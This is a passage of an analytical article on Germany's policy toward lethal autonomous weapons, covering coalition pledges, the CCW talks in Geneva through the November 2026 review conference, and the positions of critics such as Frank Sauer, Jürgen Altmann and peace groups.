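# The German dispute over lethal autonomous weapons: arms-control critics and the federal government

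## What the dispute is about and what the coalition agreements promised

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013, German governing parties have repeatedly pledged to work towards outlawing such weapons. Arms-control researchers and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, accuse successive governments of doing less than they promised. They argue that these governments settled for weaker proposals at the United Nations and bought weapons with artificial intelligence.

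The Reuters reporter Shalal described the dispute in March 2019 in *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*. The coalition parties had twice endorsed a ban, but the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was pushing for a non-binding declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed anything stronger. Germany has since come to support a binding treaty with a narrow ban.

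### Selecting a target and attacking it

The definition above comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Most states in the UN talks support it, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler 2022), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank. The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how sophisticated its software is. According to the Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2018), the federal government's academy for security policy, military planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Machines already help with many of these steps, and few people object. The dispute is about letting machines perform the two tasks that the Red Cross calls the "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it.

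Some weapons have long performed both functions. A system that protects a ship or a base against incoming missiles has only seconds to react, so the crew switches it on and lets it pick out and shoot down targets. Even many critics accept this. The chapter *Autonomy in weapons systems* in the online course nonproliferation-elearning.eu treats defence against "lifeless incoming munitions" as a legitimate use, provided people set suitable limits on where and for how long the machine may fire.

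A loitering munition, a single-use attack drone that circles an area until it dives on a target, is a harder case. It is a remote-controlled weapon if an operator watches the camera picture and chooses the target, but an autonomous weapon if software compares the picture with stored target patterns and starts the dive itself. In the second case, a soldier still decides to launch the drone and where to send it, but nobody decides which vehicle or person it attacks, or when.

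Critics object that a machine cannot reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, since the difference often depends on context and social meaning. When it gets this wrong, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Some researchers add that killing people by algorithm violates their dignity, even if every victim is a lawful target, because the machine treats them as data points. Another worry is that two sides' systems could react to each other so fast that a crisis turns into a war before anyone can step in. According to nonproliferation-elearning.eu, this strategic risk is the biggest incentive for regulation in many countries.

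### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. In November 2013, the same month the German parties drafted their first pledge, the members decided to begin talks in 2014, as the defence blog Augen geradeaus! reported in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013). The meetings were informal at first, but since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has met in Geneva to prepare texts for the member states. The UN calls the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

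The expert group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text that all the others want. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues give Russia as the example. Russia called meaningful human control over such weapons indispensable but opposed any addition to existing international law, and the group could not agree on new rules while Russia held that position. Only about eighty states attended the meetings. The UN General Assembly can outvote objectors, but its resolutions are not binding.

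The talks could produce a treaty or a political declaration. A protocol to the CCW is a treaty and legally binds the states that join it. The campaigners' model is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, with which states banned these weapons in the 1990s before armies had used them. A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal duty. Governments can agree on one more easily, and it may be a step towards a treaty, but a state that departs from it risks only its reputation. Germany and France proposed such a declaration in 2017.

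The ban on blinding lasers is a limited precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. According to nonproliferation-elearning.eu, blinding lasers were niche weapons that armed forces could give up with little loss. Many militaries expect autonomy to change warfare as much as the move from the horse to the combustion engine did. That makes a ban more urgent for its supporters but also much harder to achieve.

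### The critics and the ministries

The best-known German researcher among the critics is Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich. He has belonged since 2010 to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of scholars formed in 2009. The physicist Jürgen Altmann is another German member. ICRAC's warnings prompted Human Rights Watch to assemble the campaign, which, according to Shalal, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, also of ICRAC, co-founded.

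Thomas Küchenmeister, the campaign's spokesman in Germany, directs Facing Finance, an organisation that looks into where banks and investors put their money. Two peace groups also belong to the coalition: the Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK), one of the country's oldest, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The DFG-VK joined after a meeting of nearly a hundred campaigners in Berlin in March 2019. The campaigners chose Berlin partly because they thought the German government might take the lead.

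The critics had some unexpected allies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in its *Report on Activities* (2020), records that the main association of German industry, the BDI, urged the government to work for a new treaty. The German Informatics Society, with 20,000 members, asked for more ambition, and the head of the Protestant Church's council called for a ban. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2019, 72 percent of Germans opposed such weapons and 14 percent supported them. In May 2019, the chief executive of the arms maker Rheinmetall told shareholders that the company did not develop, make or sell "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The value of such a promise depends on how the speaker defines "autonomous", and the coalition pledges have the same weakness.

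Two federal ministries deal with autonomous weapons. The Foreign Office speaks for the government on arms control. The defence ministry is responsible for the German armed forces (Bundeswehr) and their equipment, and a steering group in the ministry checks whether new weapons are lawful. The ministries have not always agreed. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues suspected in 2022 that differences between them were one reason why Germany, unlike France, still had no national position on autonomous weapons. All three worked on a research panel funded by the Foreign Office, so they knew it better than the defence ministry.

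### Four coalition agreements

A coalition agreement is the written programme on which German parties form a joint government. It commits the partners politically, but no court enforces it. CDU and CSU, the conservative sister parties, first made the pledge with the Social Democrats (SPD) in 2013, and the three parties renewed it in *Ein neuer Aufbruch für Europa* (2018). The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP reworded it in their *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* (2021). CDU, CSU and SPD left it out of the chapter on foreign and defence policy in their *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025).

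| Year and parties | Weapons covered | What the parties promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: CDU/CSU, SPD | "Fully automated" weapon systems that take the decision to use weapons away from humans | To work for outlawing them under international law |
| 2018: CDU/CSU, SPD | Autonomous weapon systems beyond human control | To reject them and outlaw them worldwide |
| 2021: SPD, Greens, FDP | Lethal autonomous weapon systems "completely" beyond human control | To reject them and actively advance their international outlawing |
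| 2025: CDU/CSU, SPD | None named in the foreign and defence passages | A general, long-term commitment to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament |

All three pledges use the German word *Ächtung* or its verb, and much of the dispute comes from that word. It can mean a legal ban, or that the international community declares something unacceptable. In English, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots translated the verb as "ban" in the 2018 pledge, its German section translated the noun as "international rejection" in 2021, and Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues chose "outlawing". An earlier paper from the same institute, SWP (2021), noted that the German wording does not require anything legally binding.

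In 2013 the parties included the adjective *völkerrechtlich*, "under international law", which is hard to satisfy without a treaty or something close to one. The later pledges use "worldwide" and "international" instead, and a joint statement could satisfy either. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots maintained that the 2013 and 2018 agreements both committed Germany to work for a new treaty. That is a fair reading of the 2013 agreement, but it goes beyond the wording of the 2018 one.

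The 2021 coalition agreement made the pledge alongside other promises on military technology. The three parties wanted early arms-control initiatives on artificial intelligence and tighter international control of armed drones. They also agreed to let the Bundeswehr arm its own drones, under "binding and transparent" conditions, to protect soldiers on missions abroad. In the defence passages of their 2025 agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD named artificial intelligence and uncrewed systems, "also combat-capable" ones, among the technologies they wanted to promote and bring into the armed forces. They set no limit there on what such systems may decide. Leaving out the earlier pledge does not revoke it, and a government can pursue aims in Geneva that its coalition agreement does not mention. But critics can no longer cite such a pledge from the governing parties' own agreement, as they could under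 the 2021 coalition.

### What "completely" leaves out

The 2018 agreement refers to weapons *der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen*, roughly "removed from human command". In 2021 the parties added *vollständig*, "completely", which greatly narrows the pledge. Somebody launches every loitering munition, chooses the area it will search and usually decides what kind of target it should look for. If the munition then selects and attacks a tank by itself, it is an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross definition, but it was never completely removed from human command.

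In Geneva in 2021, France and Germany explicitly distinguished between fully and partially autonomous weapons. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, the two governments wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons, which they defined as those that can select a target, start an attack and also change their own mission. They wanted rules for partially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets within a framework set by human operators. Most of what worries the critics, including a drone that chooses which tank to attack, belongs to the partially autonomous group.

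The previous government was already applying the narrow limit that the 2021 coalition wrote into its programme. *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), the federal government's written reply to Green members of parliament, covered only "conceivable" future weapons over which humans would have no power at all. It expressly excluded weapons with autonomous "partial functions", and gave mine clearance and military protection systems as examples. Elsewhere in the reply, the government rejected weapons that take from humans the decision to use force "against persons", which leaves its position on attacks against vehicles and equipment unclear.

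The new agreement also added the word "lethal". Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues objected to that restriction in the French and German positions because weapons not meant to kill can still cause great suffering and are hard to distinguish from lethal ones.

In 2018 Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, then head of the Bundeswehr's Cyber and Information Space Command, told an event linked to the Munich Security Conference that Germany had no intention of procuring autonomous weapons. He added that the country had to prepare to defend itself against other states' use of them, according to Digital Watch's *Germany not to acquire autonomous weapons*. In July 2018 the federal government went further and told parliament that the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or partly autonomous weapon systems, only remote-controlled ones and "automated" ones that follow pre-programmed algorithms. But a defensive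 gun that follows a program may also select and shoot at targets without human intervention, and the Red Cross would count it as autonomous. The government's assurance, which is true under its own definition, could therefore be false under the one its critics use.

The Greens had asked whether the government would pass a national law against autonomous weapons, whatever happened in Geneva. In the same reply, the government said it planned no such law, arguing that international humanitarian law and arms-control agreements already bound Germany.

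### The campaign's reaction in 2021

The campaigners had hoped that a government that included the SPD and the Greens would go further. Before the election, Kevin Kühnert, deputy chairman of the SPD, and the Green member of parliament Katja Keul had promised to support a binding ban, and the Green manifesto contained a similar commitment. During the coalition talks, the campaign offered the negotiators its own draft text. The campaign asked for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that "operate unpredictably and can select and engage human targets", and for binding rules, rather than a ban, on other weapons that select and engage targets without human control.

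The negotiators had a proposal containing "legally binding" in front of them, but the parties did not adopt it. In *New German "Traffic Light Coalition" Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021) wrote that the German section was "deeply disappointed" that the agreement contained neither "legally binding" nor "meaningful human control". By the second term, the critics mean that a person has enough understanding, foresight and power to intervene to be answerable for an attack. Küchenmeister accused the new government of continuing the "irresponsible tradition" of its predecessors. The critics were right that both terms were missing, but their complaint that the coalition "merely rejects" the weapons is a little unfair, because the parties also undertook to push actively for an international *Ächtung*.

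Küchenmeister also insisted that autonomous weapons already existed and that their use was growing, whereas the previous government had discussed only future weapons in its answers. Marius Pletsch of the DFG-VK feared that the stalemate in Geneva would continue if German diplomats were as unambitious in the next round, due that December, as the new agreement was.

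## The government's case and its record at the UN

Critics accuse the German government of telling voters it wants a ban on autonomous weapons while backing proposals in Geneva that commit nobody to one. The government responds that a ban has little value unless the countries that build these weapons accept it.

### The argument for consensus

If Germany, Austria and Mexico gave up autonomous weapons by treaty while Russia, China and the United States went on developing them, few weapons would disappear, and German soldiers might have to fight an enemy that had them. The government is open about this military concern. In 2026, far-right AfD members of parliament asked whether NATO countries' purchases of loitering munitions could set off an arms race. In its reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung 2026), the government called credible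 deterrence, including with AI-supported loitering munitions, essential to German security.

The same reasoning explains the government's commitment to the CCW. The main military powers take part in the talks there, and because members decide by consensus, any text they adopt will have those powers' agreement. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, Germany (2024) called the convention "uniquely suited" to the task. It argued that states could reach a text acceptable to everyone only if they kept working on the points that divided them.

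The government's third argument concerns France. Because France is a nuclear power with a large arms industry, a proposal it backs is harder to dismiss as coming from countries with nothing to lose. According to *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a 2018 analysis by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, Berlin wanted a common position with Paris even more after Donald Trump's election. France was unwilling to support a full ban, so the common position had to be weaker. The government could still present this as progress, since states that have promised to keep humans in control may later find it easier to put that promise into a treaty.

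The weak point is the consensus rule, which gives a veto to the states that the government wants to persuade. Those states have no reason to hurry. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines avoided this problem by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. Most of the world's states joined it, but in 2025 five NATO members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave, which is roughly what one would expect from the German argument.

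### A declaration instead of a ban, 2017 to 2019

Germany and France submitted their joint paper to the expert group in November 2017. It was the first concrete proposal for dealing with the weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a study from parliament's office of technology assessment. The two governments started from the premise that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that states knew too little about them to write comprehensive rules. They proposed four things:

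- a political declaration that humans would continue to take the final decision on lethal force and keep sufficient control over lethal weapons, and that international humanitarian law applied in full;
- voluntary steps to build trust, such as comparing how states check the legality of new weapons and inviting observers to demonstrations;
- a later code of conduct with politically binding rules on developing and using the weapons;
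- a committee of technical experts to keep governments informed about new developments.

The German government told parliament in 2018 that an international *Ächtung* was "currently not achievable" because the CCW's members were too far apart, and gave this as its reason for proposing a joint declaration. This weakens its position because it implies that a declaration would not count as the *Ächtung* that the coalition parties had promised.

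Most delegations welcomed the paper as a constructive step, and the government reported that many states had promised support. In the Bundestag study's assessment, however, the declaration largely repeated the minimum that states had already agreed on in their meeting reports. By November 2018, 28 states wanted an outright ban. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, held that declarations and codes of conduct could not replace binding rules, and asked for a moratorium until such rules existed.

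The compromise was also meant to win the military powers' support, and it failed at that too. The United States thought it premature to negotiate even a politically binding document. Russia doubted that anyone could define a minimum of human control. China supported a binding protocol, but only against the use of the weapons, and it defined them as machines that nobody can stop once they are switched on, which few armies would want.

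Sauer, who attended the 2018 talks with ICRAC, had a narrower objection than the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He told ECFR that the declaration was "in fact a good first step", but he feared that some countries would sign it to make it the last step, so that the talks would end without the ban the coalition had committed itself to. The campaign rejected declarations and codes of conduct as unsuited to the problem and wanted formal negotiations on a protocol. In March 2018 it criticised Germany for going along with French reluctance.

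Foreign Minister Heiko Maas raised expectations in September 2018 when he asked other countries to support his "initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded. German diplomats, however, were still offering the declaration. At a conference he hosted in Berlin in March 2019, Maas said that "new rules are needed" but did not propose negotiations on a treaty.

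Campaigners who gathered in Berlin the following week answered the government's argument about allies by saying that Germany should lead them. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, told reporters, "You cannot lead from the rear." Noel Sharkey predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany backed a ban. That was optimistic, given the French position at the time. But some European politicians were ready to go further than their governments. In July 2019 the Green member of parliament Katja Keul led a successful effort to have the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a security organisation with 57 member states, call for support for negotiations on a ban.

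At the United Nations on 26 September 2019, the foreign ministers of Germany, France and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on lethal autonomous weapons as part of the "Alliance for Multilateralism", a Franco-German initiative. Human Rights Watch's statement *‘Killer Robots’* called the declaration "ambiguous", and also "unambitious" because it fell far short of a treaty. The ministers had endorsed work on a "normative framework", which some governments took to mean voluntary guidelines and others a new treaty. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, nevertheless saw the declaration as one more step towards an "inevitable treaty". A month earlier, Russia and the United States had again opposed proposals to negotiate one.

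"Hedging" is a fair description of the government's policy in these years. The minister spoke of a ban while his diplomats offered something that the government itself did not regard as an *Ächtung*, and the next stage in their plan was a code of conduct rather than a treaty. The government told parliament openly why it had chosen this course, so this was not deceit. But it gave up the demand for a ban in the hope of winning over the major powers, which did not change their positions.

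### A narrow ban and rules for the rest, 2022 to 2025

Germany's position hardened in 2022, when it joined France and other states in a working paper that proposed banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. It built on the distinction Berlin and Paris had drawn between the two categories in 2021. Dahlmann, an arms-control researcher at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, saw clear convergence between the working paper and those of other groups of states (Dahlmann 2023).

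Dahlmann also pointed out that the Foreign Office and the defence ministry, which both contributed to the German position, had little national guidance beyond, in essence, two sentences in the coalition agreement. The 2022 paper acknowledged that states still had to work out at national level how to put human control into practice. Germany was therefore asking other countries to accept a standard it had not yet spelled out for its own armed forces.

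By November 2024 the government was promising to work towards "an effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons within the CCW and towards rules for other weapons with autonomous functions. Germany's paper of that month does not use the words "legally binding", but a prohibition within the CCW would take the form of a binding protocol. The government had thus moved a long way from its 2017 position that regulation was premature. The paper was more accommodating on human control, where Germany saw broad agreement on the substance, "whatever language countries choose". That left room for the United States, which prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement" to the campaigners' "meaningful human control". The critics think the wording matters, because the American formula allows for cases in which less human involvement is better.

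The clearest change came on 5 September 2025, when Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the expert group's "rolling text" was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to begin. The group's Dutch chair had been developing this draft since 2024, revising it after each round of talks. The 42 states included Germany, France and more than a dozen other NATO members. Britain did not join them, and the British organisation Article 36 complained about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

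Article 36 thought that signing a statement like the one Germany joined was "a very low level of ask". The draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the organisation considers critical for protecting civilians. The statement also referred to "an instrument", which can mean a treaty or something weaker. In 2023 the members had told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, counted the states behind the draft in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) and noted that some of them had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument.

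The German government set out its view in its spring 2026 reply to the AfD. It distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wanted an international ban on the fully autonomous weapons and international rules for those with autonomous functions. The AfD had asked how this fitted with Germany's work on NATO technical standards for autonomous systems. The government answered only that the responsible units in the two ministries worked closely together.

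The charge of hedging is mostly unfair for 2022 to 2025. Germany wanted a prohibition, said so in its own name and called for negotiations when Britain would not. France joined Germany, which gives some support to the government's claim that patience with France would work. The charge does apply to the ban's narrow scope, which left the weapons that armies are buying to rules that states had yet to write.

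### The expert group's report of September 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and its last session began on 31 August. By the end of that week, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiations based on the draft. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members, enough to open negotiations if the CCW decided by majority vote.

Under the consensus rule, American and Russian delegates could insist on cuts. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists what the group took out:

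- a reference to ethical standards, although the affront to human dignity is one of the main arguments against the weapons;
- the explicit reference to human rights;
- the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI.

The group also weakened or removed passages on how to apply existing law. One of these covered when a state must review an autonomous weapon again, for instance after a software update, which can change the targets a weapon picks even though the weapon looks the same. One person familiar with the talks described the process to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts" (quoted in Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

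The group adopted by consensus a report containing elements that negotiators could build on. But the result is awkward for the German argument, because the United States and Russia obtained a weaker text than the one Germany had called ready for negotiation a year earlier, without agreeing to a treaty in return.

### Two proposals for a treaty mandate

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning the elements into a treaty, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Neither Germany nor France sponsored the proposal. A state can support a proposal without sponsoring it, and Germany did favour a binding treaty, but Belgium's sponsorship shows that NATO membership did not prevent a state from signing on. Sponsoring the proposal was an opportunity for Germany to take the leading role that campaigners had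 been urging on it since 2019.

On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee at the CCW's review conference in November, proposed a slower plan, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly on 29 October to call on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

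The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, wanted negotiations to finish within a year. It urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch made a similar appeal in *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (Human Rights Watch 2026), warning that civilians would remain unprotected if states did not act decisively.

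### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russian delegates refused to adopt the agenda unless the other states sharply restricted the right of the European Union and other observers to speak, which blocked all formal meetings. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

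After a night of negotiations, the delegates settled for much less, keeping Schialer's date but dropping his draft protocol. According to a dpa news agency report in the Pforzheimer Zeitung, *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), government experts are to discuss further elements until 2028 and then recommend whether these should lead to a binding treaty.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, which had blocked formal negotiations. The dpa report gives more weight to the United States, which opposed a negotiating mandate, and mentions reservations from Israel, Belarus and Britain. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "some people are hiding behind Russia". If Meyer was right, the German strategy faces another difficulty, because two of the states that held back, the United States and Britain,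 are Germany's allies.

Germany entered the conference favouring a binding treaty on the two-tier model. According to the Pforzheimer Zeitung, however, the German delegation made clear during the conference that it would accept less rather than block consensus.

Thomas Küchenmeister called the new mandate "soft as wax" and saw no ambition to ban autonomous weapons soon or regulate them comprehensively. He said the arms race would go on unchecked. He also doubted that keeping a soldier in the process would help much, because a soldier with only seconds to check whether an AI's suggestion respects humanitarian law hardly exercises control.

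Judging by its earlier statements, the government would likely answer that holding out for a treaty was the worse option, because the old mandate was about to expire and the talks in the CCW could have ended altogether. It could also say that the new mandate keeps a treaty possible, and that no German threat would have changed the American or Russian position. That last point is probably right, since nearly 100 states wanted binding negotiations and could not overcome American and Russian objections.

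But by signalling in the middle of the negotiation that it would settle for less, the government told its opponents that they could refuse without consequences. The campaign had asked states to turn down an open-ended mandate instead, which might have pushed the treaty's supporters to negotiate elsewhere. "Hedging" is therefore a fair description of Germany's position in November 2026 in a limited sense, because Germany supported a binding treaty only as long as its support did not endanger the consensus.

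## What the critics want and where they differ

The critics all want people to stay in control of weapons, but they disagree about what the law should forbid. Frank Sauer wants a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would still allow a good deal of autonomy. Jürgen Altmann wants to ban autonomous weapons, apart from close-in defences, mainly because he fears that they could start a war by accident. The peace groups want above all to stop machines from targeting people.

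Altmann would ban a loitering munition that searches open country for tanks and attacks them on its own. The campaign's 2021 draft text would allow it under binding rules, because it does not target people. Sauer would first ask whether the soldiers using it can foresee what it will hit and take responsibility for the result.

### Sauer's duty of human control

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, defines autonomous weapons by function, as the Red Cross does, rather than as a separate kind of weapon, and concludes that they already exist. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives on radar stations without supervision, and Patriot air-defence batteries, which the Bundeswehr also has, can fire without human input. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, written evidence to a Bundestag subcommittee in November 2019, Sauer (2019) called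 it undisputed that the Bundeswehr already used autonomy in its weapons, despite the government's assurance the year before.

Sauer does not want to ban a category of weapon, because almost any weapon can acquire the critical functions through new software, and nobody can tell from the outside whether it has them. A treaty therefore cannot list and count autonomous weapons the way older treaties counted tanks or missiles, and instead has to set rules for what people must do.

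Sauer also does not object to autonomy as such and accepts it for defence against incoming shells. He acknowledges that autonomous weapons have wider military advantages because they can operate without a radio link, attack in swarms and, above all, react faster than remote-controlled ones. But he thinks the legal, ethical and strategic risks outweigh these advantages if armies use autonomy against all kinds of targets without rules.

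Sauer's legal worry is that software recognises patterns but does not understand what is happening. In *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, an interview in International Reports, a journal of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, he gives the example of a Kalashnikov gun turret with image recognition. The turret would almost certainly fail to notice that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender, and if it killed such a soldier, it would be hard to say who was criminally responsible. Sauer concedes that machines may one day follow the laws of war better than they do now, so this argument could become weaker.

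Dahlmann (2019) told the same subcommittee in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung des Unterausschusses Rüstungskontrolle, Nichtverbreitung und Rüstungskontrolle* that lawyers also disagree on whether humanitarian law already requires human control. If it does, weapons without such control are illegal today. Otherwise, a weapon can pass a legal review as long as soldiers could use it lawfully in at least one situation. A new treaty would settle whether human control is required.

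The strategic argument depends less on how good the software is. Sauer fears that autonomous weapons could react to one another in ways nobody planned, as trading algorithms sometimes do when they cause market crashes. He cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which forces switched their weapons to fully automatic operation to show resolve. In one case, the machines then used force that the humans had not intended.

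One war game is weak evidence, and Sauer's other example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, better shows what a person can contribute. In 1983 Petrov's early-warning system reported several American missile launches. He judged it a false alarm, partly on a gut feeling and partly because he did not fully trust the system. However, a ship's crew under missile attack has only seconds to think, not the minutes Petrov had.

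Sauer therefore demands different degrees of control in different situations. A frigate's crew can keep control by switching on the automatic mode only briefly, on the open sea and against missiles. For an AI-assisted tank gun in a city, he would require a person with a clear view of the situation to trigger every shell. This approach is more workable than a blanket ban, but how strict the duty is depends on who interprets it, and an army that wants more autonomy can always argue that the context allows it.

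In 2023, Sauer went further in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, proposing that Germany also give up weapons that target only people, for example by recognising faces, body heat or gait. He and the peace groups agree on this point.

### Altmann and the risk of accidental war

Altmann, who wrote about strategic stability with Sauer in 2017, shares his fear of escalation but gives it more weight. Most of the debate in Geneva had been about whether machines could obey the laws of war. Altmann (2019) told the Bundestag subcommittee in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* that it was at least as important to ask whether these weapons would make war more likely.

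He argues that remote-controlled drones are good enough against an opponent without air defences, so armies are building autonomous weapons to fight an equal, who will have them too.

Altmann imagines two fleets of autonomous weapons watching each other at close range during a crisis. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, so each side must program its machines to react at once or risk losing them. In his scenario, a sensor mistakes a flash of sunlight for missile exhaust. One machine fires in response to the supposed attack, the other side's machines respond, and a war begins that neither government wanted. The two sides cannot test their systems together, so nobody can predict how they will interact. Stock exchanges introduced an emergency stop after their first flash crashes, but there is no authority above the states that could stop two fleets.

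Putting a person in charge of each fleet does not fully solve this problem. An operator can hardly make a responsible decision in a few seconds, but one who waits to make sure may lose the fleet if the attack is real. This is also a difficulty for Sauer's proposal, and it helps explain why Altmann wants a binding international ban on the weapons themselves, with an exception for close-in defence systems that have an automatic mode.

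Altmann also criticised the definition Germany was using. In a 2014 draft that still applied in 2019, the defence ministry counted a weapon as a lethal autonomous system only if it was meant primarily to kill people and could learn. In Geneva in 2018, German diplomats added that it had to be able to develop self-awareness. No machine is likely to have that for a long time, so the definition postponed the problem indefinitely. It also excluded weapons that could select and attack targets without learning, which Altmann expected within five to ten years. This is his strongest criticism of the government, because a ban based on that definition would not have covered any weapon that an army was planning to buy.

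### The peace groups and human dignity

In November 2024, Elvin Çetin of the DFG-VK and Jennifer Menninger of the German section of WILPF set out ten demands. In *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, they measured the government against the Foreign Office's 2023 guidelines for a "feminist foreign policy", which promised to protect civilians and listen more to countries in the Global South. They wanted Germany to add a ban on weapons that target people to its two-tier approach, and to bring a resolution to a vote at the United Nations to start work on a treaty, as states had done in the General Assembly for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

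Çetin and Menninger acknowledged that Berlin publicly supported binding rules but complained that it did too little to bring them about. Germany had praised regional conferences on autonomous weapons in the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone, but the Foreign Office had not officially taken part in any of them. It attended a larger conference in Vienna in April 2024, but by November it had not endorsed the final declaration.

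The main reason for banning machines that target people is human dignity. Dahlmann, who worked at SWP in 2019, told the Bundestag that whoever decides to kill must recognise the victim as a human being, understand the special value of a life, and reflect on whether this particular killing is justified, and that a machine can do none of these things.

A cruise missile does not recognise its victims either, but Dahlmann answers that somebody normally chooses its target before launch. The user of an autonomous weapon specifies only a class of targets, and the machine picks the individual. That difference is real, and it is also consistent with the ban on anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them.

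Others object that dignity is too vague a concept for a treaty. Sauer replies that humanitarian law is full of hard-to-define concepts, such as proportionality. In Germany the argument also has constitutional weight, because Article 1 of the Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because doing so would treat the passengers as mere instruments for saving others.

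Dahlmann points out that if autonomous killing violates dignity in this sense, the state may not weigh dignity against military advantages. But few of the critics are that strict. Sauer would let a frigate under massive attack fire automatically at everything approaching, even if some of the aircraft have pilots. In his 2019 evidence he justified this exception by weighing lives against each other and putting the crew's protection first, but in 2021 he wrote that such an exception must not rest on weighing lives. The exception is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with an absolute rule.

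The peace groups also have practical objections. Face recognition makes more errors with some skin colours than with others, and a machine may mistake a disabled person's movements for a threat. Çetin and Menninger also want the rules to cover software that only proposes targets, which goes further than Sauer's proposals. Their example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Çetin and Menninger accept that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but officers reportedly approved its suggestions with little checking.

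A ban limited to weapons that target people would not cover those aimed at objects. Altmann criticised the German definition for this omission, since the objects may have people inside. A machine that attacks a tank selects and kills its crew, just as it would infantry outside. The campaign would regulate these weapons rather than ban them, which puts its position on them close to Sauer's.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also favours a general ban on using autonomous weapons against people. In June 2026, its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the November review conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a protocol. After the conference ended without any such negotiations, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council on 24 November. In the heading to her speech, the ICRC (2026)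 wrote that no weapon or technology should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

### The call for a national guideline

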